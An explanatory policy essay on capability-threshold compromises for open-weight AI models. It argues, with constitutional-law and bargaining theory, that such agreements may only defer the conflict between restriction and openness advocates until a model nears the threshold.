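# The deferred-conflict problem in capability-threshold compromises on open AI models

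## What is a capability-threshold compromise on open AI models?

A capability-threshold compromise is an agreement that lets developers publish AI models for anyone to download if the models fall below a stated level of dangerous ability, and applies restrictions above that level. The idea took shape in 2023 and 2024 as a way to settle a dispute between two groups. Restriction advocates want to limit the release of sufficiently dangerous models, whoever builds them. Openness advocates want models to stay freely available to support competition, outside scrutiny and a wider spread of power.

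### Open weights

Training a large AI model produces a set of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company that trained the model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude. It can also let anyone download the weights, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did with R1 and Qwen. Models released this way are called open-weight. "Open source" is a stricter term, and most open-weight models don't meet it because their developers keep back the training data and code.

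A person who has the weights can run the model unobserved on private hardware and train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning). Nobody can take the weights back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which puts off many casual users, but copies that people have saved or reposted survive. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once and suspend abusers' accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one.

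Developers also lose control of a model's safeguards when they release its weights. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can easily undo that training. Filtering harmful material out of the training data is a sturdier method. Bengio and colleagues report that it prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce useful ability. They still identify the real-world effectiveness of all such methods as a gap in the evidence. Licences offer little help. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence forbade military use, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

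### The case for restriction and the case for openness

Restriction advocates argue that few people know how to make a biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome sequence. A model that advised as well as one of those people would offer the same help to anyone who downloaded it and removed its refusals. No one can recall released weights, and Özcan and colleagues warn that without advance testing, the world may learn that a model was dangerous only after people have misused it. It also helps little to consider only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what available models and tools already allow, because a series of small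 increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

The argument's factual claims are its weakest part. Experts disagree about how much skill these weapons require, and Karnofsky himself acknowledges that controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might stop an amateur who had perfect advice.

Openness advocates argue that if the best models stay closed, every firm and public agency that needs them must rent them from a handful of companies. Open models promote competition and are often cheaper, as a Stanford HAI issue brief notes, and a small business can choose among several. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that access to the weights lets auditors search them for hidden defects, specialists adapt them to medicine or law, and hospitals run them without sending patient records to anyone. By August 2025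 developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Qwen alone.

The commentary concedes that withdrawing an open model may be impossible, but argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident evidence of unacceptable risk and milder remedies fail. DNA suppliers, banks and security firms still provide other defences. Evidence of unacceptable risk was thin in 2024 and has since grown. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

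The two camps agree on the main technical fact but disagree about what follows from it. Restriction advocates favor acting on weak evidence because a developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld but cannot recall one it wrongly released. An openness advocate can reply that dependence on a few suppliers is also hard to reverse once an economy has grown around them.

### The five pieces of a threshold compromise

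The camps found much common ground at a meeting in Italy in April 2024. Eighteen people signed the resulting statement in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), including staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the open-model group EleutherAI as well as of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed that, for the vast majority of models, open release had so far done no known harm that outweighed its benefits, and that some future models might warrant a more restricted release. They thought the remaining task was to draw practical lines in specific cases. Özcan and colleagues sketch one such line, with open access for most systems and downloads only for vetted researchers once a model exceeds defined safety thresholds.

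Any rule of this kind has five pieces, and a negotiator can leave any of them vague.

- What the rule measures: an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, or a stand-in for ability, such as the amount of computation that went into training.
- The level at which different rules begin to apply.
- Who measures, which includes who picks the tests and who has the last word on an ambiguous result.
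- The consequence, meaning what the developer or the government must do once a model has crossed the level.
- How the parties may revise the rule, or suspend it.

The trigger is the finding or event that counts as crossing the threshold. It depends on the measure, the level and who does the measuring, so a dispute over any of these is also a dispute over whether the consequence should take effect.

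### Karnofsky's weapons adviser

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer gives a worked example of such a rule. He calls the general form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published similar safety frameworks.

In the example, the rule measures a model's ability to act as an interactive adviser to someone who wants to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a "substantial chance", for instance above 10 percent, of succeeding with a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He does not say how much damage is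 catastrophic, but offers Covid-19 as a reference point, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. Karnofsky (2024) was more specific a few months later in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, where he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

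Measuring this is hard because the decisive experiment would have volunteers make and release a weapon, with and without the model's help. Karnofsky lists substitutes from most to least expensive. Volunteers could attempt comparable laboratory steps with a harmless organism. A human expert could stand in for the model over chat, which would show the steps where advice matters most. Question-and-answer tests are the cheapest substitute and the most common in 2024, but they are strictly easier than the real task.

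A model that does badly on easy tests is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be one, so these tests become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky therefore proposes the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in principle, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would not prove that the model is dangerous, but he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that it is and act accordingly. He also suggests a buffer, so that the consequence applies when tests show that the capability is near. The trigger in this example is therefore a judgment based on proxies, and reasonable people can disagree about it.

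Under the voluntary frameworks of the time, developers made that judgment by testing their own models, and they promised to inform their boards and bring in outside auditors. In the primer, either a company or a regulator might adopt the rule. Karnofsky thought the scheme would eventually need qualified external auditors and regulation, and that governments might be able to write such rules in about two years. He does not say who should prevail when a developer and an auditor disagree.

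The consequence is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

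Publishing the weights breaks both conditions, so the rule, read literally, forbids open release above the level. Karnofsky does not go that far. He sees "a case for" banning the open release of such a model, but adds that some risks might justify tighter security at closed developers without justifying the loss of open models' benefits. He also says it is an open question how any particular commitment applies to open models. His example therefore doesn't settle the part of the rule that matters most to the dispute over openness.

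The primer is equally loose about revision. Karnofsky expected many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 to look ill-conceived after a year or two, so the rule has to be changeable. He also describes an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the agreement comes close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has suggested wording under which the developer would first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The developer would still decide whether to invoke the clause.

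A US government proposal from the same summer has a level and a measurer, but it doesn't require anyone to act when the level is reached. NTIA (2024), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, opposed restrictions on the open-weight models then available and called for monitoring. NTIA's *Recommendations* give each risk a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. When an indicator meets its threshold, the government "should consider intervening".

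### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Because capability is so hard to test, some rules instead use a compute threshold, a stated amount of training computation counted in arithmetic operations. More computation has generally produced more capable models. A developer can also estimate the amount before training starts, and two people who calculate it should get about the same answer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a compute threshold, and the EU's AI Act also contains one.

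A model's size is an inaccurate guide to its abilities. NTIA gives an example based on the number of weights. The executive order's definition of a potentially dangerous model mentioned "tens of billions" of weights. Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, met that description. The later Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, did not, although it beat the larger model on several standard tests. Some AI tools for biological design have only hundreds of millions of weights and would fall outside the definition. Counting operations has a similar weakness, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and Bengio and colleagues observe that progress comes increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A size threshold can also catch large models that are harmless. NTIA would therefore use such counts as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

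Under a compute threshold, the parties have little room to dispute whether a model has crossed it, but plenty to dispute whether crossing it matters. Under a capability threshold, they can agree in advance that crossing matters and then argue about whether a model has done so.

### Why both camps can sign

Karnofsky called the if-then commitment an "appealing compromise" between people who think the dangerous capability could come immediately and people who think it is far off, if it ever comes. The first group expects real safeguards, while the second expects little more than some testing. They can disagree about the forecast as long as they agree that certain situations would call for certain measures. His point was about timing, but it also applies to openness. Representatives of Meta, then the best-known company publishing model weights, had said they could imagine models too dangerous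 to release, and Meta and Mistral, the French developer of open models, were among the sixteen companies that pledged in 2024 to set thresholds.

Invented figures show how the bargain works. Suppose an openness advocate sees a 5 percent chance that any model will reach the threshold while the agreement lasts, and counts the resulting restrictions as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, which the advocate may accept in exchange for an end to calls for restriction now. A restriction advocate who puts the chance at 60 percent, and counts the restrictions as a gain of 100, expects to gain 60 from the same clause. Both gain by signing, because their forecasts differ. If a model does reach the threshold, that difference disappears, and the openness advocate who accepted an expected loss of 5 faces a loss of 100. The easiest way to avoid it may be to deny that the model has crossed the threshold.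 In the discussions that Bateman and colleagues describe, some participants hoped that better tests would show how close models were to a danger zone, while others expected the zone's location to stay in dispute however good the tests became.

The deferred-conflict argument holds that a threshold compromise settles nothing and only postpones the dispute until a model nears the threshold. By then companies have invested more in the models at stake and more customers depend on them, so lobbying is heavier, and the decision is supposed to rest on tests that experts interpret differently. If the argument is right, restriction advocates stopped pressing their case when it was easiest to win, and openness advocates gained a delay. Defenders of the compromise can answer that agreeing in advance on a threshold, who measures it and what follows from crossing it makes a difference, because a developer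 that wants to release the model must then break a public promise rather than merely decline to make one. The question is which account fits what companies and governments do as a model approaches the threshold, and whether any earlier arrangement can make developers keep the promise.

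## What does such a compromise settle, and what does it leave open?

Restriction advocates and openness advocates can sign the same agreement because they expect different futures. They also weigh the harm of a catastrophe and the benefits of free access differently, and they disagree about who should hold power over the technology, including the power to decide who else may use it.

People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Two biologists might both expect that within two years a model will be able to give expert advice on weapons, yet disagree about whether stopping its release is worth the loss of openness. Two others might agree that nobody should publish the model but disagree about whether the company that built it or a government agency should keep it.

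A capability threshold can settle the disagreement about forecasts. It settles the disagreements about values and power only if the parties also agree in detail on what happens once a model crosses it.

### Forecasts

The newsletter Transformer argued for thresholds during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to write and follow safety commitments. Critics of the bill wanted policy based on evidence, and the article conceded that nobody had yet seen an AI system help an amateur design a biological weapon. Its answer was if-then commitments, which specify in advance what evidence would count.

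The article calls this approach "worldview-agnostic". That is fair as far as forecasts go because, as Karnofsky argued, the parties can sign without agreeing on when the capability will come. Asking for a trigger also helps test sincerity, since a person who demands evidence but won't say what evidence would be enough may simply want no regulation.

According to the article, the compromise leaves open what to do if the capability does arrive, a question that involves values and power. Transformer thought it was too early to write particular commitments into law, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. It preferred a law requiring companies to adopt their own commitments, which would let each developer decide what to do if the capability arrived.

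### Between 1 percent and 20 percent

Suppose both sides agree on the chance that publishing a model will lead to a catastrophe. A restriction advocate counts the catastrophe as a harm of 1,000 and the benefit of openness as 10. An openness advocate counts the harm as 100 and the benefit as 20. These figures are invented, and only the ratio within each pair matters.

Each side wants to restrict the model when the chance of harm multiplied by its size is greater than the benefit. Each side's cut-off is therefore the benefit divided by the size of the harm, which is 10/1,000, or 1 percent, for the restriction advocate and 20/100, or 20 percent, for the openness advocate.

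| Chance of catastrophe | Restriction advocate: expected harm against a benefit of 10 | Openness advocate: expected harm against a benefit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5: release | 0.5: release |
| 5% | 50: restrict | 5: release |
| 30% | 300: restrict | 30: restrict |

Both sides sign an agreement to "restrict when dangerous". It settles what to do at 0.5 percent and at 30 percent. At 5 percent the dispute returns, and each side can claim in good faith that the agreement supports its position, since each took "dangerous" to mean the level at which it would restrict.

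Better tests would help the two sides estimate the chance but wouldn't move either cut-off, because each side sets its cut-off according to its values. If a new generation of models raised the chance from 0.5 percent to 30 percent, the two sides would agree before the jump and after it. Gradual progress would keep them in the disputed range for longer. Imprecise tests would also prolong the dispute, because an evaluator who can say only that the chance is between 0.5 and 30 percent lets each side choose the figure it prefers.

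The parties could settle the matter by agreeing on a number, say 10 percent, and each would then know what it had conceded. At 9 percent, the restriction advocate would have to accept a release with an expected harm of 90 for a benefit of 10. At 11 percent, the openness advocate would have to give up a benefit of 20 to avoid an expected harm of 11.

In Karnofsky's example of the weapons adviser, the 10 percent figure is the chance that a particular would-be attacker succeeds with the model's help. An openness advocate can accept this figure and still argue that hardly anyone will try, so the chance of a catastrophe stays well below 20 percent.

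Even an agreed threshold is incomplete unless the parties also agree on what happens to a restricted model. Its developer may sell access to it, a government may take custody of it, or, as Özcan and colleagues propose, vetted researchers may download it. An openness advocate who fears concentrated power will judge these outcomes very differently. Suppose the advocate counts a six-month delay before publication as a loss of 5, and permanent control by one company as a loss of 60. With the harm still at 100, the cut-off is 5 percent for the delay and 60 percent for permanent control. The parties therefore cannot sensibly say how dangerous a model must be to justify restriction until they know what the restriction is.

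### Agreement without shared reasons

Signing an agreement without settling the underlying dispute is often a good idea. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on an outcome, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. He regards this as a source of stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements also play a large part outside the law, including in democratic debate.

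Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes two kinds of incompletely theorized agreement. People may agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires, or agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right. He thinks the abstract kind is crucial to making a constitution and the particular kind to living under one.

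"Restrict when dangerous" is abstract. A more specific rule would bar anyone from publishing a model that has guided novices through a named laboratory procedure until a named agency lifts the hold. A person who fears a pandemic and a person who fears dependence on a few suppliers might both accept that rule for different reasons. Abstract phrases can work in constitutions partly because courts keep applying them to new cases, but a voluntary agreement among AI developers has no court to do this.

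Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They want scholars who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with scholars who worry about much more capable future systems. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is close to the dispute over open models. Both groups might support norms of caution in publishing AI research, some because criminals could exploit it now, others because of the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open.

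They also describe where such agreements fail. One source of division they list is the probability that people require before they will support far-reaching action, which might be 1 percent for some and 20 percent for others, and they doubt that this is easy to resolve. An agreement that skips such questions can be brittle, because the parties don't know where its limits lie, and it "might suddenly break down" over a question they hadn't considered. They call it a stopgap, and warn that signing too early can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst case is an agreement on vague principles alone, which hides the disagreement without producing any action, so they advise keeping to concrete policies.

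The threshold compromise is more fragile in one respect than anything Stix and Maas propose. In their examples, both groups want the policy to operate, though for different reasons. Under a threshold compromise, the openness advocate signs partly in the hope that the restrictions will never apply, so the agreement comes under strain when they first do.

### Schmitt and the "dilatory" formula

The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt gave a critical account of such agreements in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). Schmitt detested party politics and welcomed the Nazi one-party state in 1933, but his distinction between two kinds of compromise is still useful. In a genuine compromise, each side concedes something and the text settles the point. In an apparent compromise, the parties agree only to postpone deciding the real controversy, by adopting a "dilatory formula", an ambiguous wording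 that satisfies every demand.

Schmitt's main example is the school compromise in Germany's Weimar Constitution of 1919. One article made the common school, for children of every confession, the basic principle, but also gave separate standing to the wishes of parents, which in practice meant church schools. Other articles recognized state schooling and required religious instruction that followed the churches' principles. Any law that put these articles into practice would have to choose among them. Schmitt thought lawyers were wasting their time searching the text and its history for the drafters' intention, because the drafters had deliberately left the question undecided. Trying to establish what the signatories of a threshold compromise meant by "dangerous" could be futile for the same reason.

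Schmitt also noticed that postponement usually favors one side. When a constitution suspends a decision, the existing arrangement usually continues. Developers are generally free to publish open-weight models, so leaving the consequence of crossing a threshold vague favors openness advocates until somebody specifies it. Parties seem to have exploited this effect in a case Schmitt describes. The Weimar Constitution called for an end to existing state payments to churches but left unclear whether governments could start new ones. According to a study he cites, parties on the right and the Catholic Center kept discussion away from this question, and so kept a ban out of the text.

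Events may also settle a postponed question in a way that nobody negotiated. In 1875 the French National Assembly wrote constitutional laws that left room for the monarchy to return. Two years later, President Mac-Mahon dissolved parliament, and voters again elected a republican majority. Schmitt holds that this episode settled the question in favor of the republic and left the president's power of dissolution with no practical force, even though the text still granted it. The first disputed model could have a similar effect on a vague threshold. If its developer releases it and faces no consequences, later developers will point to that case whatever the agreement provides.

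Schmitt nevertheless conceded that postponement can be "politically clever and reasonable", so long as the parties have already made the essential decisions. Whether they have done so for open models is debatable. A restriction advocate could argue that the essential decision, that some models are too dangerous to publish, has been made and only the details remain. But the participants at the 2024 meeting in Italy agreed only that some future models *might* warrant a more restricted release, so the essential decision has yet to be made.

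### When deferral is wise

Constitutions contain many examples of deliberate postponement. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) examines clauses that leave a question to a future legislature, usually with the words "by law". Of the 981 national constitutions in its sample, 59 percent left at least one of 120 listed questions to ordinary law.

They explain deferral by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and political effort of reaching agreement, and error costs arise when a decision turns out to be wrong. Deferral is wise when agreement now would be very slow or politically difficult, or when later decision-makers will know more. They illustrate the second case with South Africa's 1996 constitution, which required the state to widen access to land but left the method to parliament. Later governments could then change the grant system as they learned which kinds of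 farm succeeded. Across their data, each additional "by law" clause was correlated with a roughly 5 percent lower risk that the constitution would be replaced, though they suspect that very heavy deferral has the opposite effect.

Refusing to defer a conflict can endanger the whole agreement, as happened with Kenya's 2010 constitution. Church groups wanted it to ban abortion outright, while a committee of experts wrote in broader access on medical grounds. The dispute became the biggest topic of the referendum and for a time looked likely to defeat the constitution, though it passed with 67 percent of the vote. The case also shows why a promise to regulate appeals to both sides of a dispute, because both wanted a rule on abortion and each expected to shape it. Insisting in 2024 on settling every consequence for open models might likewise have led to no agreement.

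Deferral becomes dangerous when the stakes are high. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law needed to create them never passed, and Ginsburg and Dixon connect that failure to the gridlock that preceded a coup nine years later. Iraq's drafters left the sharing of oil revenue to future legislators, who had not passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. Iraq's constitution also called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, but forming the committee took almost a year, and its proposals then stalled in parliament. Ginsburg and Dixon conclude that early review can simply postpone the difficulty of reaching a decision without giving the conflict time to ease.

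Another of their cases is a bargain that rested on forecasts. At the American constitutional convention, southern delegates let Congress regulate commerce by simple majority in return for a twenty-year bar on federal interference with the slave trade. Some historians think the delegates expected population growth in the southwest to give them control of Congress by the time the bar expired. The growth went to the northwest instead. A threshold compromise carries the same risk, since at least one side must be wrong if they sign because their forecasts differ.

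Ginsburg and Dixon's reasoning supports deferring some parts of a threshold compromise more than others. It makes sense to leave the choice of tests open, because researchers will learn which ones predict real danger. They may also learn how much harm open models do and how concentrated the AI industry becomes. They are less likely to discover how much a catastrophe should count against the loss of openness, so waiting for better information is a weaker reason to leave open what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If a decision has to wait, a "by law" clause at least specifies who will make it, while vague wording leaves that in dispute too.

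For high-stakes questions, Ginsburg and Dixon recommend an interim default, a rule that applies until someone makes the final decision. Australia's constitution set provisional rules for federal elections, and parliament took seventeen years to replace those on one matter, but the delay caused no practical harm. With an open model, the default would govern the period between a disputed test result and a ruling on it. An agreement that keeps the model unpublished during that period will work very differently from an otherwise identical one that allows publication.

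Courts postpone decisions too. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that judges used deferral in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India and Colombia. They also acknowledge the risk that delay "simply postpones an inevitable conflict".

None of these writers was discussing thresholds for open models. Stix and Maas come closest, with their warning about agreements that break down when an unexamined question arises. The deferred-conflict argument combines that warning with Schmitt's account of formulas that decide nothing and Ginsburg and Dixon's cases of decisions that later legislatures never made. Its support comes from constitutional history, so it gives reason to expect trouble with AI thresholds but can't show that it will come.

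### The case against any threshold

Some openness advocates object to the threshold itself, not to postponing the conflict. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers observed in August 2025 that companies were already converging on their own unspoken consensus to release open models behind the frontier and keep frontier models closed. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS two days before it released the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls.

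To this kind of advocate, a compromise that keeps weaker models open gives up what matters, because people would still depend on a few suppliers for the most capable models. The commentary calls this dependence "digital feudalism". A fixed threshold also becomes more restrictive as technology advances, because more of the models that people want to use lie above it. The offer to leave models below the threshold alone is therefore worth less each year.

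The commentary also raises a legal objection. Several US states have tried to make developers liable for what other people do with their models, with exemptions for models that cost little or used little computation to train. This creates a "regulatory cliff". An open developer whose model outgrows the exemption faces liability of uncertain extent, and can't reduce it by monitoring users or cutting them off, as a closed developer can. The standards meant to show what counts as reasonable care come mostly from closed companies' practice.

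The commentary would still allow governments to require developers to get outside testing before a release, share the results with the US and British AI institutes, and document why they decided to publish. Governments could also restrict tools that have no plausible lawful use. The commentary's demand for confident evidence before any restriction on general-purpose models is itself a high threshold, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict.

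Özcan and colleagues reverse the burden of proof and would open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. If there is little evidence either way about a new model, it stays closed under their rule and is released under the commentary's, though both sides could describe their position as "restrict when dangerous".

The commentary defends its own rule partly by claiming that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is hard to reconcile with several companies' own biological-weapons tests from 2025. The objection about power doesn't depend on that claim, because even a correct finding that a model is dangerous doesn't settle who should control it. Restriction advocates could answer the objection by also placing limits on whoever holds a model that crosses the threshold. A company that keeps a dangerous model closed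 might have to sell access to everyone on equal terms, let outside auditors inspect the weights, and publish them once defenses had improved enough.

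## Is the dispute harder to settle once the threshold is reached?

Whether a postponed dispute gets harder to settle depends on what changes while the parties wait. If only the evidence changes, waiting should help, because the parties will know more when they decide. But in disputes over open models, the money at stake, the interested parties and the balance of political power also change.

### A promise that costs more to keep each year

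A government can make the best possible plan, keep the same goals, learn nothing new, and still prefer to do something else when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, and a government can encourage this by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build, and army engineers later put up the levees.

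The mathematics is short. Let *S* be social welfare, *x₁* and *x₂* what people do in the first and second periods, and *π₂* the government's policy in the second. When the second period arrives, *x₁* is history, so the government chooses the policy at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan at the outset satisfies the same equation with one more term on the left,

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)],

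which is the effect that expecting the policy had on people's earlier behavior. A government that decides afresh each period leaves this term out. Kydland and Prescott stress that it isn't being short-sighted, since it weighs the whole future correctly. Nothing makes it count the influence that its choice, once people foresaw it, had on the past.

Businesses that build on open models resemble the people on the flood plain. Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting the next generation of open models would prevent an expected harm of 50. It would cause losses of 20 if the businesses had kept a second supplier, and 80 if they hadn't. If businesses expect the government to enforce the threshold, they keep a second supplier, and the government enforces it because the losses are smaller than the harm prevented. If they expect it to back down, they don't keep one, and the government backs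 down because the losses would be larger. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a developer who dislikes the threshold benefits from every customer without a second supplier.

Developers' own promises face a simpler problem. Suppose a developer promises not to publish the weights of any model that crosses the threshold. Breaking the promise would cost it $2 billion in fines, lost contracts and damaged trust. The gain from breaking it, in customers and influence, starts at $0.5 billion and doubles every six months, so it exceeds the loss after a year. The promise is still worth making today, since it earns goodwill and requires nothing of the developer until a model crosses the threshold.

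| Months after the promise | Gain from breaking it | Cost of breaking it | Better for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Keep it |
| 6 | $1 billion | $2 billion | Keep it |
| 12 | $2 billion | $2 billion | No difference |
| 18 | $4 billion | $2 billion | Break it |
| 24 | $8 billion | $2 billion | Break it |

The promise holds only if a model reaches the threshold within a year. Tripling the fixed penalty to $6 billion extends that period only to about twenty-one and a half months. If the developer sees only an even chance that anyone will impose the original penalty, the expected cost is $1 billion and the promise holds for six months. A penalty that also doubled every six months would keep pace with the gain indefinitely. If the gain levelled off below $2 billion instead of continuing to double, the promise would hold whenever a model reached the threshold.

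Governments do keep some time-inconsistent promises. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone copy it, yet few people would seriously propose cancelling patents for that reason. Governments presumably keep them because they want more inventions in the future. A developer that expects to deal with the same regulators and customers for years has a similar reason to keep its word, so long as the gain from breaking it once doesn't outweigh what it would lose afterwards.

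A rule can be flexible and still be binding. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe one course of action in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A threshold compromise is the second type. It constrains a developer only as far as the agreement fixes the response in advance, and the developer keeps much of its discretion if it is the one who judges whether the threshold has been reached.

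### Knowing which side of the rule you are on

People agree on a rule more easily when they don't yet know how it will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, describe someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which later votes she will win. She expects to be in the majority on some questions and the minority on others, so she wants a rule that works well for the average member. They compare her situation to that of players discussing the rules of a game before they start.

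They also describe when she would hold out for a rule that favors her own group. She would have to foresee which questions will arise and that the generally sensible rule would decide some of them against her. She would also have to know of another rule that would decide those questions in her favor, expect to gain more from it than she would lose elsewhere, and get everyone else to accept it.

Companies negotiating over open models in 2024 knew much about their own positions. Mistral had little reason to doubt that limits on publishing weights would affect firms like itself. But nobody knew which company would build the first model to cross a threshold, in which country, or how much money would depend on it. Companies also switched positions, as when OpenAI published open weights in 2025 while Meta hinted that it might close its best models. Buchanan and Tullock think that people from very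 different groups can still agree on rules as long as they can move between groups. They say their theory has little relevance where people can predict permanent coalitions and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. The AI industry in 2024 was somewhere between these two cases.

In July 2024, Bateman and colleagues saw signs that the debate was becoming less polarized. Two years later the positions were clearer. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicted in 2026 that the US government would ban or indefinitely delay the next open-weight model meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and that the model would most likely come from a Chinese company. Once people can guess whose model a general rule would affect, the rule is also a decision about particular firms. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), by July 2026 the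 two leading closed-model companies in the US were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of them.

Heavier lobbying doesn't necessarily favor openness. Interconnects expected any capability threshold for government review to rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed companies lobby more effectively. Advocates of restriction could end up with limits that fall mainly on open models, while companies with equally capable closed models continue much as before.

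Knowing who is affected also changes each company's bargaining power. Buchanan and Tullock observe that when a decision needs everyone's agreement, each person has a monopoly on her own consent and can try to claim the whole benefit of the deal. An agreement among AI developers has a similar problem, because a single developer can defeat its purpose by publishing a dangerous model. While every model is far below the threshold, no developer can demand much in return for its cooperation. When only one or two companies have a model near it, the others need their consent, and those one or two can demand large concessions.

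### Bargaining while power shifts

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war. Fighting wastes resources, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than war would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. The states may also be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement.

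The second problem is acute when one state is getting stronger. It can promise to stay moderate, but both sides know it will demand more once it can. Fearon points out that the weakening state may attack early even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival had grown stronger. More honesty wouldn't help, since the two states may already understand each other perfectly.

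Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces this to a single condition. Let *B* be the total value the two sides have to divide, *M₁* what the rising side could secure now by fighting, *M₂* what the declining side could secure now, and *M₁′* what the rising side could secure by fighting one period later. Leaving aside any discount on future gains, bargaining breaks down when

M₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

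The left side is how much stronger the rising actor becomes, and the right side is what both actors would save by not fighting. Powell traces the same mechanism through studies of coups, civil wars, and political parties that place a policy inside a bureaucracy to protect it from their opponents. The last case is the closest to AI policy.

Suppose restriction advocates and openness advocates are contesting a policy worth 100 in each of two years, so *B* is 200. An all-out political fight wastes a tenth of the value, and the winner decides the policy for the rest of the period. If restriction advocates have an 80 percent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 144 to them and 36 to openness advocates, and a deal would save the 20 that fighting wastes. Now suppose that after a year of investment and growth in the industry, the restriction advocates' chance falls to 20 percent. Openness advocates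 could then expect 72 from fighting over the second year, so they would not settle for less. The most they can credibly offer now is all 100 of the first year plus 28 of the second. That makes 128, which is less than the 144 restriction advocates can expect from fighting now, so no credible deal can satisfy them. The deal fails because openness advocates' expected value from fighting rises by 36, which is more than the 20 a deal would save. If the restriction advocates' chance fell only to 60 percent, the most that openness advocates could credibly offer would rise to 164, and a bargain would be possible.

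The example shows that the side gaining power has to make its concessions early, because nobody can rely on its later ones. A threshold compromise instead gives openness advocates what they want first and gives restriction advocates a promise. Restriction advocates wouldn't want much restriction on today's weaker models anyway, but early on, they could usefully demand things that remain in place later, such as independent auditors or a legal power to block a release.

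If the shift in power is so predictable, it is puzzling that restriction advocates signed. They may have expected a smaller shift, or thought they would lose an immediate fight. They may also have expected power to shift toward them as dangerous capabilities became harder to deny. In that case, openness advocates should insist on firm terms early, including a guarantee that models below the threshold stay open.

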